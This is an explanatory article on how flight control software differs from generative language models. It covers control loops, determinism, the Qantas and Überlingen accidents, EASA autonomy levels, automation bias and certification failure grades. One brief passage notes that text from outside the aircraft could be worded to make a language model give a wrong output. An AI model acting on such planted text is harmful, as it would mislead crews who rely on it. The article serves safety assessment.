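# Generative AI and deterministic flight control: where language-model controls apply and where they do not

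## How flight control software differs from a generative model

Flight control software runs on board an aircraft and turns the pilot's commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces, the panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a computer instead of moving the surfaces through a cable. The computer calculates how far each surface should move, and an actuator moves it. A bad command can destroy the aircraft, so aviation authorities approve this software only on detailed evidence that it meets its written requirements.

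A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text, code or plans. Developers train it on a large body of data, and its behaviour comes from that training rather than from code they write line by line. Language models, the generative models that produce text, have their own safeguards. Engineers and regulators now have to decide whether a language model may take part in a flight function, and whether those safeguards would make it acceptable there. Much of the answer depends on how generative models and flight control software work.

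### One cycle of the control loop

A flight computer runs one short program over and over. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Rival's slides on a tool that checks such programs, describes a program that sets up its variables once, then loops forever, reading the inputs, computing the outputs and any values the next pass needs, writing the outputs, and waiting for the next clock tick, 10 milliseconds later. *Hackflight*, an open-source autopilot for small drones and the test case in *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023), follows the same pattern. Each pass of its main loop reads the pilot's inputs from a radio receiver, reads the sensors, runs the control algorithm and sets the motor power.

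The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described the control loop of the Airbus A330 airliner in unusual detail when it investigated a 2008 accident. Three identical sensor units measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it. Each sends the pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling) 50 times a second, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) 16 times a second, and the airspeed 8 times a second. A flight control computer combines measurements like these with the position of the pilot's sidestick and applies a control law, a formula for where each control surface should go. It then signals the hydraulic actuators, and position sensors report where the surfaces actually are. The aircraft responds, the sensor units measure its new motion, and the next cycle starts from those measurements. The formula need not be perfect, because any error left by one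 command shows up in the next measurement.

How fast the control loop must run depends on how much delay the aircraft can tolerate. A late correction acts on a motion that has already changed, and can amplify an oscillation instead of damping it. For the Space Shuttle, engineers first proposed 50 or 100 cycles a second, according to a history from the NASA Office of Logic Design. The people responsible for the computers pushed for a lower rate, and the project settled on 25 cycles a second, or one every 40 milliseconds, with lag limited to 20 milliseconds.

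One computer could do this work, but it could fail, so these aircraft carry several. NASA flew an F-8 fighter with digital fly-by-wire controls between 1972 and 1980. Jarvis and Szalai describe the version with three computers, which had full authority over the control surfaces and kept working after a failure. The A330 has five computers. One of its three primary computers acts as master and computes the orders for every surface, and the others can take over. Each computer contains two channels with their own processors and power supplies. One channel computes the command, and the other repeats the computation and compares the results. If the results differ by more than a set amount for more than a set time, the computer stops performing that task and the next in line takes over. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels so that a coding error in one was unlikely to recur in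 the other.

### A pitch-rate law with numbers

The control law itself can be short. In PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, the documentation of an open-source autopilot, the innermost loop for a fixed-wing aircraft compares the rate of rotation the aircraft should have with the rate it does have. It responds to the present error and to the error accumulated so far. A simplified version for pitch, which goes straight to an elevator angle (the elevator is the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose), looks like this:

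e = q_wanted − q_measured

S_new = S_old + e × Δt

elevator = (V₀ / V)² × (Kp × e + Ki × S_new)

Here q is the pitch rate, e the error, Δt the length of a cycle and S the running sum of past errors. Kp and Ki are gains, constants that engineers choose in advance to set how strongly the law reacts. The factor in front corrects for airspeed. The turning force from a given deflection grows with the square of the speed, so the law commands a smaller deflection at higher speed. V₀ is the speed for which the engineers tuned the gains.

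The numbers in this example are invented but workable. The pilot asks for a nose-up rate of 3.0 degrees per second and the gyroscope measures 2.0, so the error is 1.0. With a cycle of 0.02 seconds and a previous sum of 0.50, the new sum is 0.50 + 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.52. If Kp is 0.8 and Ki is 1.5, the bracket equals 0.8 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.52 = 1.58. The aircraft is flying at 125 metres per second and the gains are set for 100, so the speed factor is 0.64. The command is 0.64 × 1.58, or about 1.01 degrees of nose-up elevator. Twenty milliseconds later the gyroscope measures 2.1 and the error is 0.9. The same arithmetic now gives a smaller command, 0.98 degrees, because the aircraft is closer to the requested rate.

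Real control laws limit the output of such a formula. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, describes the tool in Rival's slides and includes a rate limiter a few lines long. The limiter's output follows its input but can change by no more than a set amount per cycle. Suppose that amount is 0.6 degrees and the previous command was 0.99 degrees. The new command of 1.01 degrees passes unchanged. If a faulty reading made the formula produce a command of 8 degrees, the limiter would output only 1.59 degrees in that cycle.

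An engineer can redo all of this on paper, and can say why each constant has the value it has.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model also runs in a loop. What it computes on each pass is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, called a token, which may be a word or part of one. Suppose the input is "After take-off the crew raised the landing". Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model, a neural network with up to billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights, runs these through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

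p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. If the vocabulary held only "gear", "lights" and "flaps", with scores of 5, 2 and 1, then at a temperature of 1 their probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At a temperature of 2 they would be 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%, so a higher temperature gives unlikely words more of a chance.

The software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, but it often draws at random in proportion to the probabilities because this gives more varied text. It adds the token to the input and repeats the whole computation until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

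Each loop's output affects its next input, but in the control loop that effect is measured on the physical aircraft. If the elevator command was too large, the gyroscope shows it 20 milliseconds later. In plain text generation, the feedback is the model's own text. If the model happens to sample "lights", the next pass continues a sentence about landing lights, and no measurement corrects it.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

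Engineers call flight control software deterministic and language models non-deterministic. "Deterministic" can refer to at least three properties, and a program can have one without the others.

The simplest of these is repeatable output, which means that the same input and the same internal state give the same result. In the pitch example, the same gyroscope reading gives a different command when the running sum differs, but the law is still repeatable because the running sum is part of its internal state. Two repeatable computers can still disagree. The clocks of the A330's paired channels are not synchronised, so the channels sample the sensors at slightly different moments and compute slightly different numbers, which is one reason the comparison between them needs a tolerance. By design, a language model that draws its tokens at random is not repeatable. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty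 Years of Specification Completeness* that even a fixed model given identical inputs is then not guaranteed to produce identical output.

A program can also be deterministic in the sense that it always finishes within a known time. Engineers estimate the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take on a given processor, and *Execution Time Analysis for Industrial Control Applications* (2014) describes this analysis as standard practice in avionics. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) applies it to a very small drone whose detection loop has to run every 5 milliseconds. The analysis put the worst case at 2.7 milliseconds, or 2.89 with interruptions by other tasks. The researchers also had the processor record the longest time it actually needed. Their bound holds only if the sensors are healthy and respond as fast as their data sheets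 specify. Such a bound is also not easy to get. Even for the small Hackflight program, with a mature commercial tool, the analysts had to supply a good deal of information by hand, including how long each sensor takes to respond.

Programmers restrict flight control code so that it can be analysed. The C programs that Cousot and colleagues analyse contain no unbounded recursion and never request extra memory while running. A language model does not fit these restrictions well, because the number of passes it makes depends on the text it produces. A cap on length limits the number of passes but may cut off the answer.

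The remaining property, and the one certification depends on most, is that the behaviour derives from stated requirements. An engineer starts from what the aircraft must do, derives what the system and then each piece of software must do, and documents every link. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, the links at the most demanding assurance level run in both directions, as Zietsman explains. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts as a defect in the evidence even if it works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that a large neural network may have thousands of weights that perform basic arithmetic, and that nobody can trace them to a higher-level requirement. An engineer can explain why Kp is 0.8 in the pitch law, but can't give that kind of explanation for any single weight in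 a neural network.

Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings of determinism. Zietsman, who is arguing for his own framework, conflates two of them by treating random sampling and the missing link to requirements as one failure of determinism. The FAA's roadmap classes some AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and a few pages later refers to "the stochastic nature of AI". Both descriptions can be true, since a trained network may always give the same output for the same input while the evidence that its outputs are correct remains statistical.

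### Deterministic software can still be wrong

None of the three properties guarantees that the requirements are right. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three sensor units began sending brief spikes of false data. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

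The ATSB traced the command to a rule for handling the angle of attack. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then used the current average for one sample, without comparing the sensors again or applying a rate limit. A single spike did no harm, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first got through because it was present when the hold ended. The false readings were 50.6 degrees and the true angle was about 2, so the average came to roughly 26 degrees. An A330 normally flies at between 1 and 10 degrees. The software put the nose down, as its designers had intended for an aircraft about to stall.

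Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations all missed the flaw in the early 1990s. In more than 28 million flight hours, this incident was the only known case in which the flaw affected an aircraft's path. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one sensor unit cannot affect it (ATSB, 2011). Using separate programming teams gives little protection against a flaw in the specification, because each team that implements it faithfully will reproduce the flaw.

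Mathematical proof has the same limit. In November 2003 the Astrée tool proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The proof rules out faults such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage, but it does not show whether 1.2 seconds is a sensible time to hold a reading.

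### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The FAA divides AI in aircraft by whether it changes in service. "Learned AI", commonly called a frozen model, is trained beforehand and then stays fixed, while "learning AI" keeps adapting during operation. A manufacturer can assess a frozen model once, as part of the design. The manufacturer may collect data in flight and train a better version on the ground, but each new version has to go through assurance before it flies. Nobody can assess every version of a model that keeps learning, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a research topic and gives it lower priority.

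A frozen neural network can be repeatable. Its weights are constants, like Kp and Ki, and the same multiplications and additions in the same order on the same hardware give the same result. If its structure is fixed, its running time can also have a firm limit. So a small frozen network that reads sensors and outputs an elevator angle could be deterministic in the first two senses but not the third.

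Language models, like flight control software, usually do not change while in service. When a model answers the same question in two ways, it is normally because the software sampled different tokens, not because the model learned anything in between.

Much of what is called AI in aviation is not generative. The FAA's examples include vision systems that inspect parts in a factory and software that compares a component with its digital model to predict when it will need maintenance. They also include the newest collision-avoidance standard, whose risk models, the FAA says, come from machine learning. *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo, 2026) describes the agency's SMART platform as a predictive system for managing air traffic, initially planned for airspace above 24,000 feet. SMART went into use at the three main Washington-area airports on 21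 September 2026 to predict and reduce disruptions, according to *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (AirPro News, 2026). *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by November the agency had also used SMART to monitor a SpaceX test flight and was considering AI for weather prediction and certification projects. Forecasting delays does not require a generative model, and anyone choosing safeguards for an "AI-powered" system must first find out what kind of model it uses, because the label does not specify it.

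### What language-model controls are

Language-model controls are safeguards that act on a language model's inputs, outputs, behaviour or use. A prompt filter examines text before it reaches the model and blocks or changes requests the system should not handle. Grounding gives the model passages from approved documents, such as a maintenance manual, and instructs it to answer from them. An output check separately tests the finished text, for example by confirming that every manual section it cites exists. In human review, a person reads the answer and decides whether to use it.

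These controls suit systems that contain a language model and do not apply to a conventional control law. The pitch law's inputs are a stick position, a gyroscope reading and an airspeed, so there is no prompt to filter. It retrieves no documents, and its output is an angle whose permitted range is already fixed by the requirements. It produces fifty angles a second, too many for a person to review. The A330 flaw was in a rule for combining three numbers, so safeguards for generated text would not have addressed it. The controls do suit a language model that drafts an answer for a mechanic, because its input and output are text and someone has time to read the answer before touching the aircraft.

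## Deciding whether a model's output advises or commands

Depending on its connections, the same language model could draft an answer for a mechanic or choose an altitude for an autopilot, but a person would judge the output only in the first case. A function is advisory if a person can judge and reject its output before it affects the aircraft. It is authoritative if its output takes effect without that judgement, or if the person has no practical chance to reject it. Human review can protect only an advisory function, so an assessor has to decide which kind a proposed system performs before choosing controls for it.

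### Following the output to the aircraft

The assessor lists everything that receives the model's output, such as a screen, a database, another program or a radio. For each receiver, the assessor finds out what it does with the output, whether a person must act before the output goes further, and what happens if that person does nothing. The assessor follows each path until it reaches either equipment that changes what the aircraft does or a person who decides for themselves. Many systems have several paths, and the assessor treats the function according to the least protected one.

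European applicants have to do much of this work anyway. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to describe who will use the system, which tasks belong to the person and which to the system, and what happens when the system performs badly. EASA also asks them to break the system's functions down to the lowest level. Four cases show the results of such an exercise.

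The first is a tablet assistant that searches manuals. A pilot asks about a warning light, the software retrieves passages, the model drafts an answer and the pilot reads it. The output can affect the aircraft only through the pilot. But if the designers let the assistant fill in a field in the tablet's take-off calculation, its output can reach the aircraft as a speed that nobody recognises as model-generated. Omissions also need tracing, because if the answer leaves out a caution from the procedure, the pilot has nothing on the screen to reject.

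In the second case, a model suggests a radio frequency. Crews change frequency whenever they pass from one control centre to the next. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the 2002 collision near Überlingen, records one such handover. Munich told a crew to contact Zurich on 128.050 MHz, and the crew called Zurich 17 seconds later. A model could propose that frequency, the pilot could press a button to accept it, and the radio would tune itself. No control surface moves, but a crew on the wrong frequency cannot hear the controller.

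The third case is a generated route that goes into the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route as a list of named points. On the Boeing 757 in the Überlingen collision, BFU notes, this computer could be connected to the autopilot. The flight plan from Bergamo to Brussels ran through ABESI, TGO, LAMGO and ANEKI to BATTY. Suppose a model had written that list and put a wrong point in place of LAMGO. The error would have no effect when the pilot accepted the route, but the aircraft would turn the wrong way after passing TGO, perhaps long after anyone had looked at the list. A generated route is therefore a set of delayed commands, and the only good time to judge it is before the pilot activates it.

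In the fourth case, the model's output goes to an autopilot with no person in between. The model produces "descend to 35,000 feet", ordinary software turns the text into a target altitude, and the autopilot's control laws move the elevator. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, but only after noticing that the aircraft is doing something unwanted.

### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much the person hands over to them. The scheme in Issue 02 builds on a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues that divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. EASA adds authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

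| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Who can override | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user | No link to a decision | Nobody needs to | Proposed Issue 03 |
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps a person acquire or analyse information | The person | The person, who has full authority | Issue 02 |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps a person choose between options | The person | The person, who has full authority | Issue 02 |
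| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, and may decide under the person's direction | The person, or the AI under direction | The person, at every decision and action | Issue 02 |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself, and can redistribute tasks during the flight | The person and the AI share decisions | The person, at every action, with partial authority | Issue 02 |
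| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | The AI | The person, for selected decisions, after an alert | Issue 02 |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts | The AI | Nobody | Issue 02 |

Issue 02 names Levels 3A and 3B but gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment, adds guidance for Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes Level 0 and two ways of overseeing Level 3 systems: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system replaces the human monitor. The essay also reports that the draft covers large language models, which Issue 02 had left for later.

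Neither document is binding. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that its objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", though the agency may refer to them in an individual certification project. The comment period for Issue 03 ended on 12 August 2026, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the document as a proposal.

The classification rules in Issue 02 lean towards caution. A system with several functions takes the highest level of any of them, the level stays fixed for all phases of flight, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. Even with these rules, not all four cases are easy to classify.

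The manual assistant is Level 1A while it finds and arranges passages, and 1B once it recommends what to do. EASA uses the suggested radio frequency as an example of 1B, because the pilot validates or amends it. The level is less clear if the radio then tunes itself. One passage of Issue 02 says the user carries out all actions at Level 1. A later note allows automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification, but the description of 2A covers systems that automatically carry out what the user has decided. A developer could defend either 1B or 2A, though the rule about doubt favors 2A.

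A proposed route is harder to classify. Issue 02 tells applicants to leave out tasks performed by subsystems that contain no machine learning. The flight management system and the autopilot are usually conventional, so a developer could argue that the model only proposes a route and belongs at 1B. That reading fits the text, but the autopilot will still fly whatever route the pilot accepted. The EASA level describes the relationship between the AI and its user, so assigning one does not replace tracing the model's output through the conventional equipment that acts on it.

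A model connected to an autopilot is at least 2A and may reach 3A or 3B, depending on how closely anyone supervises it. At 2A the user keeps what EASA calls full authority, but the level includes both advising and commanding functions in the sense used here, as two of EASA's examples show. In one, an assistant automatically configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it, so the pilot's judgement comes before the action. In the other, the AI decides to continue an automatic landing and the pilot can break it off, so the pilot's judgement comes when the aircraft is already acting on the AI's decision.

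Another mistake would be to assign Level 0 to a model that estimates the angle of attack for a flight computer. Such a model would have no direct user and would produce only information, but the computer would use its estimate to make a decision. The Qantas accident of 2008 began with false angle-of-attack data, and the flight computers pitched the nose down in response.

### The FAA on responsibility

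The FAA's roadmap treats the subject as a matter of responsibility. Under its "Avoid Personification" principle, engineers should treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and should not describe it as a crew member. AI may perform autopilot functions, but the FAA holds that it cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, in which crew members share information and check one another.

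The FAA gives two reasons for not treating AI as a person. First, when automation takes over a task that people used to perform, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, and calling the AI a colleague makes that shift less clear. An AI may hold some control authority over specific flight functions, but the designer and the maintainer are accountable, not the AI, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. Second, pilots need to know how the system works and how it fails. A pilot who thinks of it as a person will expect it to fail as a person does, and may try to reason or negotiate with it.

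That second reason applies especially to language models, since their output reads like something a colleague wrote. EASA, by contrast, gives as its example of Level 2B a "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which it describes as sharing goals with the pilot and using natural language to rearrange their tasks. The FAA objects more to the description than to the equipment, and a manufacturer could probably present the same system to both agencies in different words.

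Issue 02 and the FAA differ more substantially over who is responsible for the result. In Issue 02, the user remains accountable for the operation at levels 1 and 2, even where the AI selects and performs actions. Under the FAA's principle, responsibility shifts towards the designer as the automation does more. The two positions are compatible, because a pilot can be accountable for the flight and a manufacturer for the product. But a design that relies on the pilot's accountability has to give the pilot a real opportunity to catch errors, which a signature on a form does not provide. The FAA also treats the fit between people and automation as a human-factors problem unless AI brings a risk that other automation lacks, so the record of older cockpit systems is directly relevant.

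### Advice that crews must follow

An output called an "advisory" can be an instruction, as in the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which contains no language model. TCAS monitors nearby aircraft and first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

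The rules make a resolution advisory close to a command, even though the procedure recommended by the airline association IATA has the pilots disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to respond immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The procedures of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, forbid a manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Only a few other warnings, such as those for a stall or approaching terrain, take priority. The procedures also caution pilots against relying on what they see, because the visible aircraft may not be the one that triggered the advisory. German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, called the system "semi-automatic" and noted that its design allows only one procedure after a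 resolution advisory, which is to follow it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo flight and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, where they collided near Überlingen. A single controller in Zurich was working two screens. The visual conflict warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, was off for maintenance. Both crews received a traffic advisory at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

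The Tupolev's pilots began to push the nose down at 21:34:56. In the same second, their TCAS instructed them to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. About two seconds later, the Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and followed the instruction to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on that flight pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls. Then the controller, who knew nothing of either TCAS advisory, repeated the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's descent steepened again.

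The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent at 21:35:19, but a call from a third aircraft overlapped with the report, and the controller did not take it in. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the resolution advisories, and all 71 people on board died.

BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations. Training objectives from August 1997, which ICAO later quoted in a letter to its member states, already called for pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instructions, but other procedures were less clear. ICAO's amended operating procedures, approved for use from 2003, required pilots to follow the advisory in such a conflict.

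The investigators also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either source of instructions could have separated the aircraft, but they collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. A coordinated manoeuvre works only if both crews comply, so the rules now deliberately leave crews little discretion.

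A system's operating procedures count as part of the path from output to aircraft when classifying the output. If an airline trained its crews to carry out a language model's emergency recommendation immediately, the model would be authoritative, however its output was labeled on the screen. The model would then need the kind of proof required for a command, because nobody would be checking its output in flight.

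### Advice that people stop checking

Advice can have the same effect as a command if people follow it out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using 80 students and a simplified flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had a computer aid, usually correct, that pointed out events and recommended responses. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

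Students at a desktop task are a poor stand-in for an airline crew, but airline pilots made both kinds of error too when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 of them through simulated flights for *Automation Bias* (1998). Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, though pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors. This weakens the case for any design that relies on formal accountability to keep the reviewer alert.

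Neither experiment involved a language model, so the percentages can't be applied to one, but they do show that the value of human review should be measured. As an invented example, suppose a model gets one radio frequency in 200 wrong. If crews catch nine errors in ten, one suggestion in 2,000 leads to a wrong frequency. If they catch six in ten, it is one in 500, four times as many with the same model. A better model may even lower the catch rate, because a pilot who has accepted several hundred correct suggestions has little reason to study the next one.

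People can also trust a machine too little. The Tupolev's commander received a correct instruction from a machine but followed a conflicting one from a person. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists both over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties of AI. On human oversight, it says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs a workable role, which EASA says includes training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover.

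### Four questions for the assessor

Whether that role is workable comes down to four questions about the person who receives the output.

1. Is there time to judge it?
2. Is there independent information to judge it by?
3. Is there a working way to reject it?
4. Is the result safe if the person ignores it?

If any answer is no, the assessor should treat the function as authoritative, even where the design documents call it advisory.

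The time available is what remains after the person has noticed the output and finished anything more urgent. Independent information must come from a source other than the model. The manual page counts, but a second answer from the same model or a summary of the passage it used does not. A way to reject the output works only if it takes effect before the output does and the procedures allow it. A button that accepts the suggestion when a timer runs out fails because it treats inaction as consent. The last question covers missing output as well as bad advice. If the flight becomes dangerous whenever the crew disregards the model, they can't really refuse its advice, and they also depend on it to produce an answer.

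A resolution advisory fails almost all of these tests. The crew has only seconds to respond, what they see outside may mislead them, the rules forbid most refusals, and ignoring the instruction may lead to a collision. The results for the four cases below assume a crew in cruise with no emergency.

| Case | Time to judge | Independent information | Way to reject | Safe if ignored | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
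| Manual search on a tablet | Yes | Yes, the manual itself | Yes, disregard the answer | Yes, the crew uses the manual | Advisory |
| Suggested radio frequency | Usually | Yes, the controller's instruction or a chart | Yes, if the pilot must confirm | Yes, the crew tunes the radio by hand | Advisory |
| Route that the pilot reviews before activation | Yes, if the review comes early enough | Yes, the filed flight plan and charts | Yes, until activation | Yes, the existing route stays active | Advisory, with conditions |
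| Route that activates itself | No | Yes, but too late | Only after the change | No, the aircraft follows the new route | Authoritative |
| Output sent to an autopilot | No | Perhaps, from the instruments | Only after the aircraft responds | No, the autopilot acts anyway | Authoritative |

The crew tends to notice a wrong frequency quickly, because a controller either answers their call or does not. A wrong point in a route gives no such signal until the aircraft turns. When the pilot reviews a route, the display should therefore mark every point that differs from the filed plan, and the system should refuse to activate the route until the pilot has confirmed the changes. The pilot should not have to do this during an approach. Without these conditions, the review amounts to accepting a long list of five-letter names with one button press.

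A slower output would weaken the autopilot case without reversing it. The function would be advisory if the model could only propose a new altitude and the pilot had to enter it. But if the model sets the altitude itself, the pilot is left to monitor the display, and monitoring is the task at which the students with the computer aid did worst. At fifty pitch commands a second, the pilot can monitor only the motion of the aircraft.

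The answers also depend on the flight conditions being assessed. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. In cruise, a pilot can read the assistant's answer about a warning light and then open the manual to compare. With an engine on fire, the same pilot may have time for only one of these. If the manufacturer expects crews to use the assistant in such emergencies, the assistant fails the first question and becomes authoritative, even though its software is unchanged.

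## Setting the level of proof a flight function needs

The assessor's second task is to grade how much harm a function could do, because the more harm it could do, the more proof it needs. Whether the function advises or commands does not determine that harm. Software that dims the cabin lights is authoritative, since nobody approves each change, but a fault in it is unlikely to hurt anyone. An assistant that helps a crew work out a take-off speed is advisory, but a wrong speed that the crew does not notice could destroy the aircraft.

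Aviation engineers use a safety assessment to set the level of proof a flight function needs. They list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. The grade limits how often the failure may happen and determines how rigorously developers must build the software.

### Five grades of failure

For airliners in the United States, the governing rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA rewrote it in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule states its main limits in words such as "extremely improbable". The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the matching numbers, describes one acceptable way to comply, and uses the same grades as EASA.

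| Failure condition | Typical effects | Must be no more frequent than | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
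| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The probability limit is approximate. Data on component failures are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated value of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition.

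The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. For Concorde, it wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. Each was allowed 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

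Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents. The FAA does not regard these figures as accident-rate targets, and says that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

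The amended rule also prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, and an applicant normally cannot justify such a failure by calculating that it is unlikely. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If one language model checks another, the applicant would therefore have to show that their failures are independent before counting them as two safeguards. Two copies of the same model, or two models trained on much the same data, may make the same mistake on the same input.

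### From the aircraft down to the software

Two industry documents, both published by SAE International in 2023, describe how to carry out the assessment. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* covers the development of the whole aircraft, including how to check that its requirements are right. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* covers the assessment itself. The FAA circular that formally recognises ARP4754 dates from 2011 and still names the previous edition, but the FAA's March 2026 notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, accepts the methods in both current editions.

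Engineers start with the whole aircraft. They grade the failures of its functions and check whether the proposed design could meet the resulting limits. They then do the same for each system. When the design is complete, they check the finished systems, and then the whole aircraft, against those limits.

The grade depends on the circumstances as well as the fault. In the generated route example, a model replaces LAMGO with a wrong point. Over flat country, with a controller watching on radar, the unexpected turn may give the crew some extra work, which would make the failure minor. Among mountains at night, the same turn could end in a crash. The FAA tells applicants to consider the phase of flight, the weather and anything else that makes a failure worse, so the manufacturer could not grade the function on the flat-country case alone.

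ARP4761A leaves out security threats, which a separate standard covers. A language model may process text from outside the aircraft, and someone could word a message to make it produce a wrong output. The safety and security teams need to agree on who analyses that case so that it isn't missed.

An applicant may also argue for a lower grade because the crew would notice the failure and correct it. The FAA allows this on three conditions. The system must provide the indication the crew relies on, the crew must recognise it, and the crew must have a reasonable chance of acting correctly in time. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is acceptable, the applicant treats the correction as "satisfactorily accomplished" in the analysis.

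A safety assessment can therefore treat a crew that would catch nine errors in ten as one that catches them all. This makes the three conditions very important, and a language model has trouble meeting the first. A monitor can often detect a failed sensor and light a warning, but a fluent wrong answer looks the same as a right one, and nothing on the display indicates the error.

### What level A software requires

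In the assessment, applicants assign a probability to a pump failure because pumps wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and a flaw in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, so they do not assign a probability to an error in the code. The FAA intends its numerical probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex software, applicants instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and code.

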